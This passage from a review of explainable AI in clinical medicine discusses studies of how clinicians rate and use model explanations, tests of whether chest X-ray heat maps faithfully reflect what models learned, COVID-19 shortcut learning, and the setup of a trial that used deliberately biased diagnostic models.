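| Usefulness | 25 | Whether any decision changed or improved |
| Performance | 23 | Whether the explanation made the difference, unless another group sees the prediction alone |
| Confidence | 22 | Whether the decision was right |
| Satisfaction | 11 | Both the model's reasoning and the user's decision |

Understanding an explanation is different from understanding the model. A nurse may read a bar chart correctly and name the three highest-scoring inputs without knowing how the model behaves. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues describe a study in which experts did this. Seventeen studies relied only on users' own reports of their understanding, which people tend to overestimate. Only two studies used questionnaires to test what users believed about how the system worked. To test whether the nurse understands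 the sepsis model, researchers could ask whether correcting the faulty thermometer would turn off the alert.

Ten studies measured how much an explanation increased users' agreement with the model's prediction. A high score means the explanation is persuasive, which is good only when the prediction is right. Just one of the 82 studies measured whether the explanation accurately described how the model reached its prediction.

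Most research teams wrote their own questionnaires and rarely reused others', so a four out of five in one study is hard to compare with a four in another. Samples were also often tiny, with 16 participants or fewer in 21 of the 41 purely quantitative studies. Only six of those 21 acknowledged this as a limitation.

### Doses chosen by 86 intensive-care doctors

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, measured influence without asking about it. They recruited 86 intensive-care doctors, from juniors to consultants, for a vignette study of sepsis. Each doctor worked through four practice cases and then 12 more, drawn from a pool of 24 patients. For every patient, the doctor chose a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for the next hour. The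 cases came in four versions:

- the patient's data alone (the baseline)
- the data and a chart of the doses that other doctors had given to similar patients
- the data and a dose suggested by an AI system
- the data, the suggested dose and an explanation

Different doctors saw different versions of the same patient's case, so the researchers could compare their doses and see how far each kind of information shifted the dose from the baseline. They measured this shift because nobody knows the correct dose for such patients.

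The suggestions came from the AI Clinician, which learned from the records of 17,083 patients. It sorts patients into 750 groups with similar measurements and recommends a dose for each group. The explanation listed the five measurements on which the patient came closest to the group's average. These are simple feature scores, quite different from LIME or SHAP. They help explain why the system put the patient in that group, but not why it recommends that dose for the group, which is presumably what a doctor would want to know. They may not even explain the grouping well. If most groups have a near-normal temperature, a patient with a normal temperature will match the group's average closely, and temperature will rank high on the list although it hardly distinguishes the groups.

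The table shows the average shift from the baseline dose, counting movement in either direction.

| Added information | Fluid (ml per hour) | Vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI dose | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI dose and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI's advice shifted doctors' doses significantly with or without an explanation, but the chart of other doctors' doses did not. Adding the explanation did not increase the influence of the advice. Doctors spent 83 seconds on a case with the explanation and 79 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

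Afterwards the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations from 1 to 5. Doctors in training gave an average of 2.22 and consultants 1.97. Nagendran and colleagues found no correlation between a doctor's rating and how closely that doctor had followed the explained advice. The doctors' attitudes to AI, recorded beforehand, also didn't predict how closely they followed its suggestions. The researchers concluded that self-reports are a doubtful way to evaluate explanations for clinical experts.

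That conclusion needs some qualification, because a doctor might find an explanation useful for exposing weak advice and then choose a different dose. The analysis would count this as a high rating with low adherence, even though the rating was honest. Most of the ratings were also low, and with so little variation a correlation is hard to detect. The ratings were accurate for the group as a whole, since the doctors said the explanations were not much use and the explanations made no difference. The experiment still shows that an individual doctor's rating is a poor substitute for measuring how much that doctor's prescribing changed.

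The experiment does not show why the explanations had no effect. The suggested dose may already have moved doctors as far as they were willing to go, or the list of five measurements may have been too crude to persuade anyone. Several doctors said the listed variables did not seem physiologically plausible. The experiment also had no correct dose to compare against, so it can show how much doctors were influenced but not whether any of the shifts were improvements or whether doctors relied on the suggestions appropriately.

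Eye tracking avoids one of these difficulties, because a doctor has to look at an explanation to use it, whether they accept or reject the advice. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) recorded where physicians looked in a realistic simulation with four types of explanation on the screen. These physicians were much more positive, giving the explanations an average rating of 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 4. But their usefulness ratings did not correlate with how often they looked at the explanations, for any of the four types. They looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but did not clearly look more at any type of explanation when the recommendation was unsafe. So they seem to have noticed that something was wrong with the advice without using the explanations to find out what it was.

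Eye tracking is also an imperfect measure, since people may stare at a chart because it confuses them. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* (2026) argues for using it alongside other measures, because neither ratings nor final decisions show whether users checked the AI's output against the original evidence.

### Eight clinicians and forty insulin records

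*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a deep model that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Three specialists agreed on a reference dose for each of 40 patient records, so the study could measure the accuracy of clinicians' doses as well as the model's influence on them. Eight clinicians, four junior and four more experienced, went through the records three times, with at least a week between rounds. They worked unaided in the first round, saw the model's dose in the second, and saw the dose with an explanation in the third.

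| | Unaided | Model's dose | Dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error (units of insulin) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence (1 to 10) | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The model's dose reduced the average error by 0.13 units in the second round, and the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12 in the third. Only the total reduction, from the first round to the third, was statistically significant. He and colleagues conclude that the dose alone contributed little and that explanations may be indispensable in some settings, but two reductions of almost the same size don't support this.

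Even the second step may not be due to the explanation. Every clinician saw the explanations last, when dosing the same 40 records for the third time, so some of the improvement could come from practice. He and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order but expect its effect to be minor, given the gap between rounds. The effects of explanation and practice cannot be separated because the study had no group that did the rounds in another order or repeated them with no explanation.

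The study also included only eight clinicians. Forty records each give a fairly precise picture of how those eight prescribe, but not of how clinicians in general would respond. He and colleagues report that the junior clinicians benefited most. Even if explanations had no effect, each of the four juniors would have a roughly even chance of doing better in the last round, and all four would improve about one time in 16. Improvement in all four would therefore be only weak evidence about junior clinicians elsewhere. A study of this size can show that an explanation is workable and suggest how large an effect a proper trial should be designed to detect.

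The experienced clinicians' accuracy hardly changed when the explanation appeared, but their confidence rose significantly. In an evaluation based only on confidence ratings, the explanation would have looked successful. The added confidence could even be a disadvantage if it makes clinicians less inclined to check a dose, though the study did not test this.

### Which explanations clinicians prefer

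In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians in Pavia, Italy, to compare three explanations for predictions of whether a COVID-19 patient needed a hospital bed or could go home. Two were post-hoc explanations of the same complex model: a chart of SHAP scores and a small decision tree that reads as a series of if-then rules. The third was built into a Bayesian network, which makes its own predictions by linking symptoms and test results to the outcome through a diagram of probabilities.

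Clinicians rated how easily they understood each explanation and how much it helped them decide. SHAP scored highest on both and the Bayesian network lowest. The infectious-disease specialists chose SHAP as the most suitable explanation 72% of the time. Emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%, and one of them said the tree resembled the mental flowcharts emergency doctors already use. Two clinicians who thought aloud while they worked spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree, and often skipped the network.

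The explanation that came directly from a model's own steps thus ranked last. This result covers only one design, and Bergomi and colleagues suspect that their training session may not have prepared clinicians to read it. They attribute SHAP's success to its simple display, which does not affect whether its scores are faithful to the model. They also checked whether each post-hoc explanation implied the same prediction as the model, and SHAP passed in all 50 cases and the tree in 48. But SHAP would pass this check even if it credited the wrong inputs, because its scores add up to the model's output by construction.

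Clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although half were wrong. They therefore agreed with at least 72% of the wrong predictions, the figure if they agreed with every correct one. The two clinicians who had described themselves as sceptical about AI agreed 90% of the time, so their stated attitude did not match their behaviour.

Some of this agreement is probably overreliance, but the study's design makes it hard to tell how much. The researchers did not record what clinicians thought before they saw the prediction. They showed the five correct cases first, which may have built trust. They counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of those decisions could reasonably have been different. Clinicians also saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, so the result isn't evidence against any one of them.

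The ranking may depend on which clinicians were asked, and a hospital that asked a different small group might well choose a different explanation. Two clinicians rated each case independently, and none of the five pairs reached even moderate agreement on how understandable or helpful an explanation was.

### Explanations that agree with the clinician

Interviews help explain what the ratings reflect. In *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model*, Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2025) watched five Danish psychologists use a model that suggests which treatment an applicant for online therapy needs. The psychologists came to trust it as its suggestions matched their own and its reasons resembled theirs. One said, "I trust it more because I agree with it", then added, "who knows if I'm wrong and this is wrong as well". Kelly and colleagues warn that such early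 agreement may encourage confirmation bias.

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) report a similar finding in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*. They interviewed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia, 12 of whom linked trust to agreement with their own thinking. The researchers showed them alerts for deteriorating patients, each with two explanations from different methods that named different factors or ranked them differently. The conflict did not much bother the participants, who said they would examine the patient anyway and cared more about whether the alert was accurate. This is reasonable, but every alert in the exercise was correct, so the interviews cannot show whether a strange explanation would help anyone catch a false alert.

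Some clinicians want an explanation only when they disagree with the model. For *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 HIV-care staff in South Carolina about a prototype that shows a patient's risk of treatment failure and explains it with LIME scores. One participant would open the explanation if the system rated a patient as high-risk but the patient seemed to be at moderate or low risk, and probably wouldn't if they agreed with the rating. Wu and colleagues see this use of explanations as a safeguard for clinicians' own judgement.

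Opening the explanation only after disagreeing with the model is a sensible way for busy clinicians to save time, and it directs their attention to cases where at least one of the two must be wrong. It doesn't protect against mistakes that the clinician and the model share, because a clinician who agrees with the model won't open the explanation.

Several of the HIV clinicians also hoped to use the scores to choose interventions. One said that if half of a patient's risk came from having no transport, that would be the first problem to fix. But a high LIME score for transport means that the model's output depends on that input for inputs close to this patient's. It does not show that a lift to the clinic would lower the patient's real risk. A clinician could therefore rate an explanation as highly actionable because they misunderstood it.

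### Do ratings reward plausibility over faithfulness?

People can judge how convincing an explanation is even when there is no computation for it to be faithful to. For the simulation in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025), researchers invented the dose recommendations and constructed four types of explanation for a fictitious AI system. The doctors could still read the explanations and form a view of them.

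The insulin study offers a more revealing test, because He and colleagues set out to make their explanations agree with medical knowledge. Their method extends SHAP to score pairs of inputs as well as single ones. It fits the scores much as Kernel SHAP does, but it also penalises scores that break medical rules. In simplified form, it minimises

misfit to the model's outputs + Σ λₖ × Constraintₖ(α)

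where α stands for the scores, Constraintₖ measures how badly they break rule k, and λₖ sets how much that rule counts. One rule discourages scores that say a rise in blood glucose lowered the recommended dose. Three specialists reviewed the explanations, and the team revised the rules until the specialists accepted the results.

With the rules, the explanation's top ten items included 80.6% of the inputs that specialists considered most important, up from 58.6%. The share of items that specialists judged correct in every respect rose from 52.5% to 74.3%. The rules changed only the explanations, not the doses the model recommended or how it calculated them.

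In one example, a patient's lunchtime insulin fell from 6 units to 3, and blood glucose after lunch then rose from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The first explanation showed this combination lowering the next recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. The revised explanation showed it raising the dose. If the first version was a sampling error, the rule corrected it, but if the model really did respond that way, the revision hid a dangerous fault. The team could have found out which was true by changing those values in the record and rerunning the model. Their test of which inputs mattered to the model overall doesn't show whether an input raised or lowered one patient's dose.

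Another rule limits how much weight the explanation can give to missing records. In the toy sepsis network, a similar rule could hide the network's reliance on the timing of lactate tests. Clinicians would probably rate the new explanation higher, even though they would learn less about the model from it.

He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations on ten cases, keeping the model's dose but shuffling the inputs and their scores. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that clinicians responded to the content of the explanations, unlike in an earlier, non-medical experiment described by Nagendran and colleagues, in which good and poor explanations had the same influence. But the benefit score combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the loss may be that clinicians felt less confident. Experts had also checked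 that every faulty explanation was medically implausible, so the test shows only that clinicians notice implausible explanations. To learn whether they notice unfaithful ones, researchers would need to show them explanations that are false but medically plausible.

Preferring plausible explanations can still be reasonable. When an explanation is faithful, an odd reason is a warning about the model, as when LIME showed that a text classifier relied on message headers. Developers lose that warning if they adjust the explanation until it looks sensible. Nagendran and colleagues point to a related difficulty: a model may be valuable because it finds patterns that doctors do not see, but explanations based on those patterns are unlikely to persuade doctors. On present evidence, plausible explanations receive higher ratings, and they can receive them even when they are less faithful. How often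 this happens is unknown because so few studies measure both plausibility and faithfulness.

### What ratings are good for

Even a faithful explanation cannot help clinicians who cannot read it or never open it. The hospital version of the insulin system shows an explanation only when the user clicks "Expand explanation", and half of the clinicians whom Rahman and colleagues interviewed wanted explanations to be simple, short and optional. Clinicians are the best judges of whether an explanation is worth a click and a few seconds of attention on a busy ward.

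Clinicians are also good at finding faults in the display. The HIV prototype numbered a patient's visits instead of dating them, and clinicians told Wu and colleagues they could not tell when the measurements had been taken. One asked whether a note about drug use was current or years old. In the Danish study, a bar chart put questionnaires with different maximum scores on the same axis, which made some symptoms look worse than others for no clinical reason. Tests of faithfulness would have missed both problems, since the numbers could be accurate.

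A readable explanation can also direct clinicians to information they have overlooked. One of the Danish test cases was a man with a fear of heights whose questionnaire totals were all low. The model suggested treatment for a specific phobia, and the explanation highlighted his answer to a direct question about whether he had one. Several psychologists had missed that answer and were surprised to find it. They could check the explanation against his record at once, so they did not have to take it on trust.

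Small samples are less of a problem for usability testing. Kelly and colleagues cite a review which concluded that five users are typically enough to reveal about 80% of usability problems. Five clinicians can find a fault such as an unreadable axis, but a trial to detect a change in their prescribing would need many more people and a known right answer for each case.

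## What heat maps on chest X-rays show about the model

A chest X-ray of 2,000 by 2,000 pixels gives a model four million inputs, and no single pixel means anything to a clinician. Developers therefore usually explain image models with a heat map instead of a list of feature scores. Grad-CAM, the best-known method, remains in wide use because it is simple and practical, according to *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity*. A radiologist can see at a glance whether the colour falls on a diseased part of the lung, but not whether the model relied on that part.

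### How software computes the colours

The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how fast the model's output changes as each pixel changes. For an image x and a score S for some diagnosis, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

If the model were a weighted sum of two pixels, S = 3x₁ − 0.5x₂, the map would consist of the weights, 3 and −0.5. In a deep network, the gradient differs from image to image and describes only how the score responds to very small changes in that image. It can be close to zero at a pixel the model relied on, because once the evidence for a diagnosis is strong, a little more may not change the score. Integrated Gradients addresses this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline image, often black, to the real image.

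Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, applied the gradient at a later stage of the computation. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter responded at each place. Filters in the last convolutional layer respond to complex patterns but still keep track of roughly where they are. Grad-CAM gives each feature map a weight, adds up the weighted maps and discards negative totals:

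αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

Here y is the score for one diagnosis, Aᵏᵢⱼ is the value of feature map k in row i and column j, and Z is the number of cells in the grid. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

Suppose y is the score for pneumothorax (air trapped between the lung and the chest wall), and the last layer has only two feature maps of four cells each.

| Cell | Map 1 value | Map 1 gradient | Map 2 value | Map 2 gradient | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
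|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 1 | −0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Top right | 0 | 0.6 | 3 | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 1 | 0.6 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0.8 | 2 | −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 |

The average gradients are 0.5 for map 1 and −0.2 for map 2, so the top left cell has a value of 0.5 × 4 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.8 and is the brightest. Yet map 1's gradient in that cell is zero, so a small change in map 1's value there would not affect the score. The cell is bright because map 1 affects the score through other cells. This cannot happen in networks that average each feature map and pass the averages straight to the output, because the gradient is then the same in every cell of a map.

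The top right cell counted against pneumothorax, but it looks the same on the screen as a region with no effect. Selvaraju and colleagues discarded negative totals because maps that included them sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

The last layer of these networks had a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Software stretches this grid smoothly over the image, so on an X-ray 2,000 pixels wide each cell is about 143 pixels wide, or 2.5 cm on a film 35 cm across. One cell could contain a small nodule, part of a rib and some healthy lung. The smoothing produces rounded patches of colour with no visible grid, which hides how little detail the map contains.

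### A highlighted heart border

A heat map can show which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. In one photograph, Grad-CAM located a cat, but the map was too coarse to show why the network had classified it as a tiger cat. Selvaraju and colleagues therefore combined Grad-CAM with a finer method, and the combined map highlighted the stripes and pointed ears. It still could not show whether the network had responded to the colour of the stripes, their spacing or just their sharp edges.

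Suppose the heat map for pneumonia highlights the left border of the heart on a chest X-ray. The model may have detected blurring of that border, which radiologists look for as a sign of pneumonia in the neighbouring lung. But the heart also looks larger when the X-ray beam passes from front to back, as it often does when a patient is too ill to stand. Because sicker patients are more likely to have pneumonia, the model could have learned to associate a large heart with the disease. The map would highlight the same area in both cases, and a radiologist who knows the blurring sign would naturally read it as evidence of blurring.

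A developer could test whether the heart's size or the sharpness of its border mattered to the model by blurring the border without changing the size, then enlarging the heart while keeping the border sharp, and comparing how the model's score changed. A property spread across the whole image, such as overall brightness, might not produce a meaningful patch on the heat map.

### Scrambling the weights

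If a heat map reflects what a network has learned, destroying what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this change in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of a network that classified everyday photographs with random numbers, one block of layers at a time, from the output back to the input. After each of the 17 steps, they recomputed the heat maps and compared them with the originals. They repeated the test with smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

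Plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed as the model lost its trained weights. Guided Backprop, which computes the gradient but drops negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed. Guided Grad-CAM, the sharper map that had highlighted the cat's stripes, also hardly changed. It multiplies the Grad-CAM and Guided Backprop maps, which adds detail but made the result less sensitive to the model.

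Integrated Gradients gave mixed results. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers randomised several blocks, although the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost immediately. The method multiplies gradients by the difference between each pixel and the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the weights are, so the shape of the picture remains visible. Whether Grad-CAM passed also depended on how the researchers measured change. On one measure of visual similarity, its maps of photographs stayed about as close to the original maps as Guided Backprop's did.

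In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a zero might be labelled "seven", and trained networks to memorise them. These networks could only guess on new images, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have taken the map for a sensible explanation.

Some of the maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a model. Adebayo and colleagues showed why this can happen in a network with a single layer of filters. The gradient at each pixel depends only on which nearby units are switched on. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area but changes at an edge, so edges stand out even if the filters are random. On a chest X-ray, an edge detector would outline the ribs, diaphragm and heart, and the result would look as if it were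 based on knowledge of anatomy.

A method can pass the test without explaining the network. A program that generated random dots from the network's weights would pass, since new weights would give new dots. Failing is not always conclusive either, because a faithful map and an edge detector may both highlight the same object when a picture contains only one. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) therefore used images with more than one object, and trained one network to name the digit in the image and another to name the shape. Guided Backprop highlighted the right object for each network and passed this version of the test.

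### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the randomisation test to chest X-rays in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*. They trained networks on 10,675 X-rays labelled for pneumothorax and 14,863 labelled for pneumonia, and tested eight kinds of heat map. A method passed if randomising all of a network's weights changed its maps more than the maps typically differed between two unrelated X-rays.

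They also measured how well each map matched the diseased area that experts had marked. One baseline was the average of all the marked areas in the training and validation images, a fixed picture that does not depend on the patient or the model. The table gives the results for six of the methods, alongside the earlier results on photographs.

| Method | Changed with the weights: photographs | Pneumothorax X-rays | Pneumonia X-rays | Matched disease better than the average picture |
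|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Grad-CAM | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided Backprop | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Guided Grad-CAM | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Integrated Gradients | Depends on the measure | No | No | No |
| XRAI | Not tested | No | No | Yes |

XRAI, which builds on Integrated Gradients by scoring whole regions, was the only method that located disease better than the average picture. It was also one of the two methods in the table that failed the randomisation test on both sets of X-rays. A hospital that chose a method by how well it located disease would have picked XRAI, even though its maps depended little on what the model had learned.

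Guided Backprop passed on chest X-rays but had failed on photographs. The two results are compatible because the tests used different images, networks and criteria for passing. One test on one kind of image therefore cannot establish whether a method is faithful.

The score for matching disease runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a map covers more of the diseased area and less of the area around it. On pneumothorax, XRAI scored 0.22, the average picture 0.14, and a network trained to outline the disease 0.40. On pneumonia, they scored 0.52, 0.47 and 0.60 respectively. The average picture does well on pneumonia, despite being the same for every X-ray, because pneumonia tends to appear in similar parts of the lung. In the pneumonia images, Guided Backprop matched the marked areas no better with a trained network than with a scrambled one, and two other methods did better with the scrambled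 network.

Arun and colleagues then compared heat maps from two networks of the same design, trained separately on the same data. XRAI's pneumothorax maps scored 0.64 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Those from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.18. When the two networks had different designs, XRAI's score fell to 0.49. XRAI was the most consistent method on both sets of images, but this is less reassuring because its maps barely change when the weights change. As with feature scores, low similarity does not prove that the maps are wrong, because the two networks may use different evidence.

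### Agreement with a radiologist's outline

Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) made the most thorough comparison with radiologists in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*. They tested seven heat map methods on ten kinds of finding. Two radiologists drew the outlines used as the correct answer, and a separate group of radiologists drew their own to provide a human benchmark. The researchers scored each heat map by its overlap with the correct outline (the shared area divided by the total area covered by either) and by whether its brightest point fell inside that outline.

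Grad-CAM generally did best of the seven heat-map methods. Averaged over the ten findings, it was 26.6% worse than the radiologists on overlap and 29.4% worse on the brightest point. The gap in overlap was widest for lung lesions, at 76.2%, and Grad-CAM generally did worse on small, elongated or irregular findings. Saporta and colleagues suspect the 14 × 14 grid is partly responsible. But on consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM overlapped the correct outlines 56.1% better than the radiologists did.

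The heat map could be poor even when the model detected a finding well. The model scored 0.969 for recognising support devices such as tubes, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the brightest point of the map fell on a device only 36% of the time. Maps matched the outlines better when the model was more confident, though the correlation across all findings was weak (0.285).

Comparing a heat map with the outlined disease tests only the map's plausibility, because the model may have relied on evidence outside the outline. Arun and colleagues give the example of a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the trapped air of a pneumothorax. A model can learn that a tube usually means a pneumothorax. A faithful map of that model would highlight the tube and score badly, because much of the tube lies outside the outlined disease. A map that highlighted the trapped air instead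 would score well but hide the model's reliance on the tube.

Saporta and colleagues point out that a poor match in their results can come from a faithful map of a model that relies on the wrong part of the image, an unfaithful map of a model that relies on the right part, or failures in both. Overlap scores cannot distinguish these cases, so a developer who trusted them might discard a good model because of a bad map. A good match can be just as misleading, because it can come from a map that tends to highlight the lungs whatever the model is doing, as the average picture does.

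Outlines could test faithfulness if researchers already knew what the model used. For example, they could train a model on images in which only a planted mark predicted the label, and the correct outline would then be around the mark. Researchers don't know in advance what a model trained on ordinary X-rays uses. If the purpose is only to show a clinician where the disease is, Arun and colleagues recommend a network trained to locate it.

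### Finding shortcuts in COVID-19 models

Heat maps have been more useful when researchers treated them as leads to investigate. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported models that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt models of this kind. Like the earlier teams, they took all the positive training images from one source and all the negatives from another. The 408 positives came from journal figures and websites, and the 112,120 negatives from a single American hospital. Any difference between the sources would predict the label, even if it had nothing to do with the disease.

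The heat maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows added to published figures, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. This suggested that the models were using shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but are not signs of the disease.

The maps alone could not establish this. The side markers are bright letters with sharp edges, so an edge-detecting method would highlight them whether or not the model used them. DeGrave and colleagues used Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over many baseline images, and argued that the method is guaranteed to assign importance to the pixels that matter. But the method satisfies completeness and linearity, the two properties behind the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, so that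 guarantee is weaker than it seems.

The researchers therefore looked for other evidence by testing the models on X-rays from hospitals in Spain. The models lost half of their predictive performance, as expected if they relied on peculiarities of the original sources. Simpler models did no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 on it.

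DeGrave and colleagues also trained a separate network to turn negative X-rays into convincing positives, and positives into negatives. The network changed the opacity of the lungs, a genuine sign of the disease, but it also frequently added or removed side markers and changed the borders of the image. These changes alone showed only how the two groups of images differed, not what the original models used, but the models reliably changed their predictions when given the altered images.

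The most direct evidence came from editing the X-rays by hand. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, then compared the effect with that of swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size.

| Edit | Change in predicted odds of COVID-19 | Random patches with a larger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | Divided by about 280 | 0 of 1,000 |
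| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | Multiplied by about 1 million | 4 of 1,000 |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | Multiplied by about 700 | 4 of 1,000 |

The last row reports a test of shoulder position. The heat maps had also highlighted the shoulders in positive images, where the shoulders tend to sit higher in the frame. Almost any crude edit might disturb a network, so without the random patches, a large change in the score would not show that the marker itself mattered. The figures come from individual images, so they show that the models could respond to markers and shoulder position, but not how often those features decided a diagnosis.

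The study also shows why testing a model at another hospital isn't enough. The difference in patient positioning appeared in the Spanish data too, so a model could use it there and still seem to be detecting COVID-19. A heat map can raise suspicion about a shortcut that such a test misses. Averaging the images from each source also made the differences in markers and borders visible, but the average images could not suggest which differences a particular model was using.

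A heat map that shows no sign of a shortcut is much weaker evidence than one that highlights a possible shortcut. *Image Embeddings Extracted from CNNs Outperform Other Transfer Learning Approaches* averaged Grad-CAM maps over two batches of 200 chest X-rays, found that they mostly highlighted the lungs and concluded that the model ignored any shortcuts at the borders. Averaging could easily hide a marker that appears in different places on different images, and a single letter may be smaller than one Grad-CAM cell. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM highlighted the lungs and heart borders, while finer gradient maps also highlighted wires, tubes and annotations. The study describes these as possible shortcuts, and the maps alone cannot confirm that the model relied on them.

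### Tests on newer image models

Many newer image models are transformers, which divide an image into patches and let information pass between any of them. The randomisation test also works on these models. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a general image classifier called HiT and found that the maps changed substantially when the weights were randomised, though less on one measure of correlation than on another. This result supports the claim that the maps depend on the model's weights, which is weaker than the paper's conclusion that the highlighted regions are what the model sees.

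Several medical evaluations from 2025 and 2026 measured agreement with clinicians instead. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist judged 150 Grad-CAM maps of a convolutional network that reads three-dimensional scans. Only 37 highlighted a slice that contained the lesion, and none highlighted the lesion's core. Attention maps from a transformer, which show how much weight the network gives to each part of the scan, did better. But the comparison changed both the model and the type of map, so the transformer may use more relevant parts of the scan, or its maps may just be easier to match to a lesion.

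*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average overlap of 0.72 between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' outlines on 912 CT images, with the brightest point inside the outline 91% of the time. These maps are far more plausible than those from the three-dimensional network, but the overlap would be just as high if the model had relied on something the maps missed.

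The developers of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, asked clinicians to review 100 of its Grad-CAM maps. The clinicians rated their plausibility 4.39 out of 5 on average and judged that 95% at least partly matched the expected abnormality. All 100 maps came from images the model had classified correctly, so the review could not show whether the maps look less convincing when the model is wrong.

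Such ratings are easier to interpret when the reviewers also see maps of known quality. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (2023) included 10 random maps and 10 made from the true outlines among the 160 that three radiologists assessed. If the random maps received fairly good ratings, that would show that the reviewers were rewarding something other than accuracy.

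None of these ratings or overlap scores tests faithfulness, so they don't show whether the failures that Arun and colleagues found in 2020 also occur in newer medical models. In 9 of the 100 maps in the PulmoX-Net review, the clinicians saw colour on an artefact, something in the image unrelated to the patient's anatomy or disease. The developers could test whether the correct diagnoses depended on these artefacts by covering the artefact in each image and running the model again, with random patches as a control.

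## Heat maps and biased advice in a trial on respiratory failure

If a heat map highlights the wrong part of an X-ray, a clinician has a reason to distrust the model's advice. The US Food and Drug Administration hoped for a similar check when it asked developers to make a model's logic clear enough for clinicians to review. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the idea in a randomised trial published in JAMA in December 2023. They deliberately built biased models and checked whether heat maps helped clinicians notice the bias.

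The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. In an online survey, they read vignettes about patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot meet the body's needs. Each vignette gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinician then judged how likely each of three diseases was to have contributed: pneumonia, heart failure, and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting narrowing of the airways. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct.

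The trial used nine vignettes. The first two came without AI advice and provided a baseline. The next six came with a model's scores for the three diseases. A standard model produced the scores for three of these vignettes, and a biased model produced them for the other three. The last vignette came with the opinion of a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map alongside the model's scores and 231 to see the scores alone.

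### Three planted biases

The trial's registry entry, the University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes the biases. Each clinician saw only one. The biased model always gave patients with a particular irrelevant feature a high likelihood of one disease, and it used the standard model's scores for the other two diseases.

| Disease | When the biased model gave it a high likelihood | What the heat map highlighted |
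|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | The patient was 80 or older | Bones, outside the lungs |
| Heart failure | The patient's body mass index was 30 or more (obesity) | Body fat |
| COPD | The X-ray had gone through a particular image filter | Areas unrelated to the disease |

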